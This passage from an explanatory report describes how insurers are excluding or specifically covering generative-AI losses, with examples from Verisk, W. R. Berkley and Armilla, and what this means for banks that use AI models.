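Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from other kinds of policy. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies cover claims by other people for injury, damage and similar harm, so the exclusions would not directly reduce a bank's cover for income lost in an outage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes.

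These exclusions depend on the role AI played in the loss rather than on whether anyone intended harm. A broad enough exclusion would apply to any claim arising from the bank's use of a model, whether someone had poisoned the model or its provider had updated it badly. A bank's cyber policy could then cover an attack on the model while its liability policy excludes the claims that follow.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims from customers and others harmed by an AI tool that performs worse than expected. This could fill part of the gap left by policies that require an interruption. But someone has to establish how well the model worked before its performance fell, so a bank that wanted such cover would need to measure its model's error rate from the start, as it would to set an error limit for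 its payment service.
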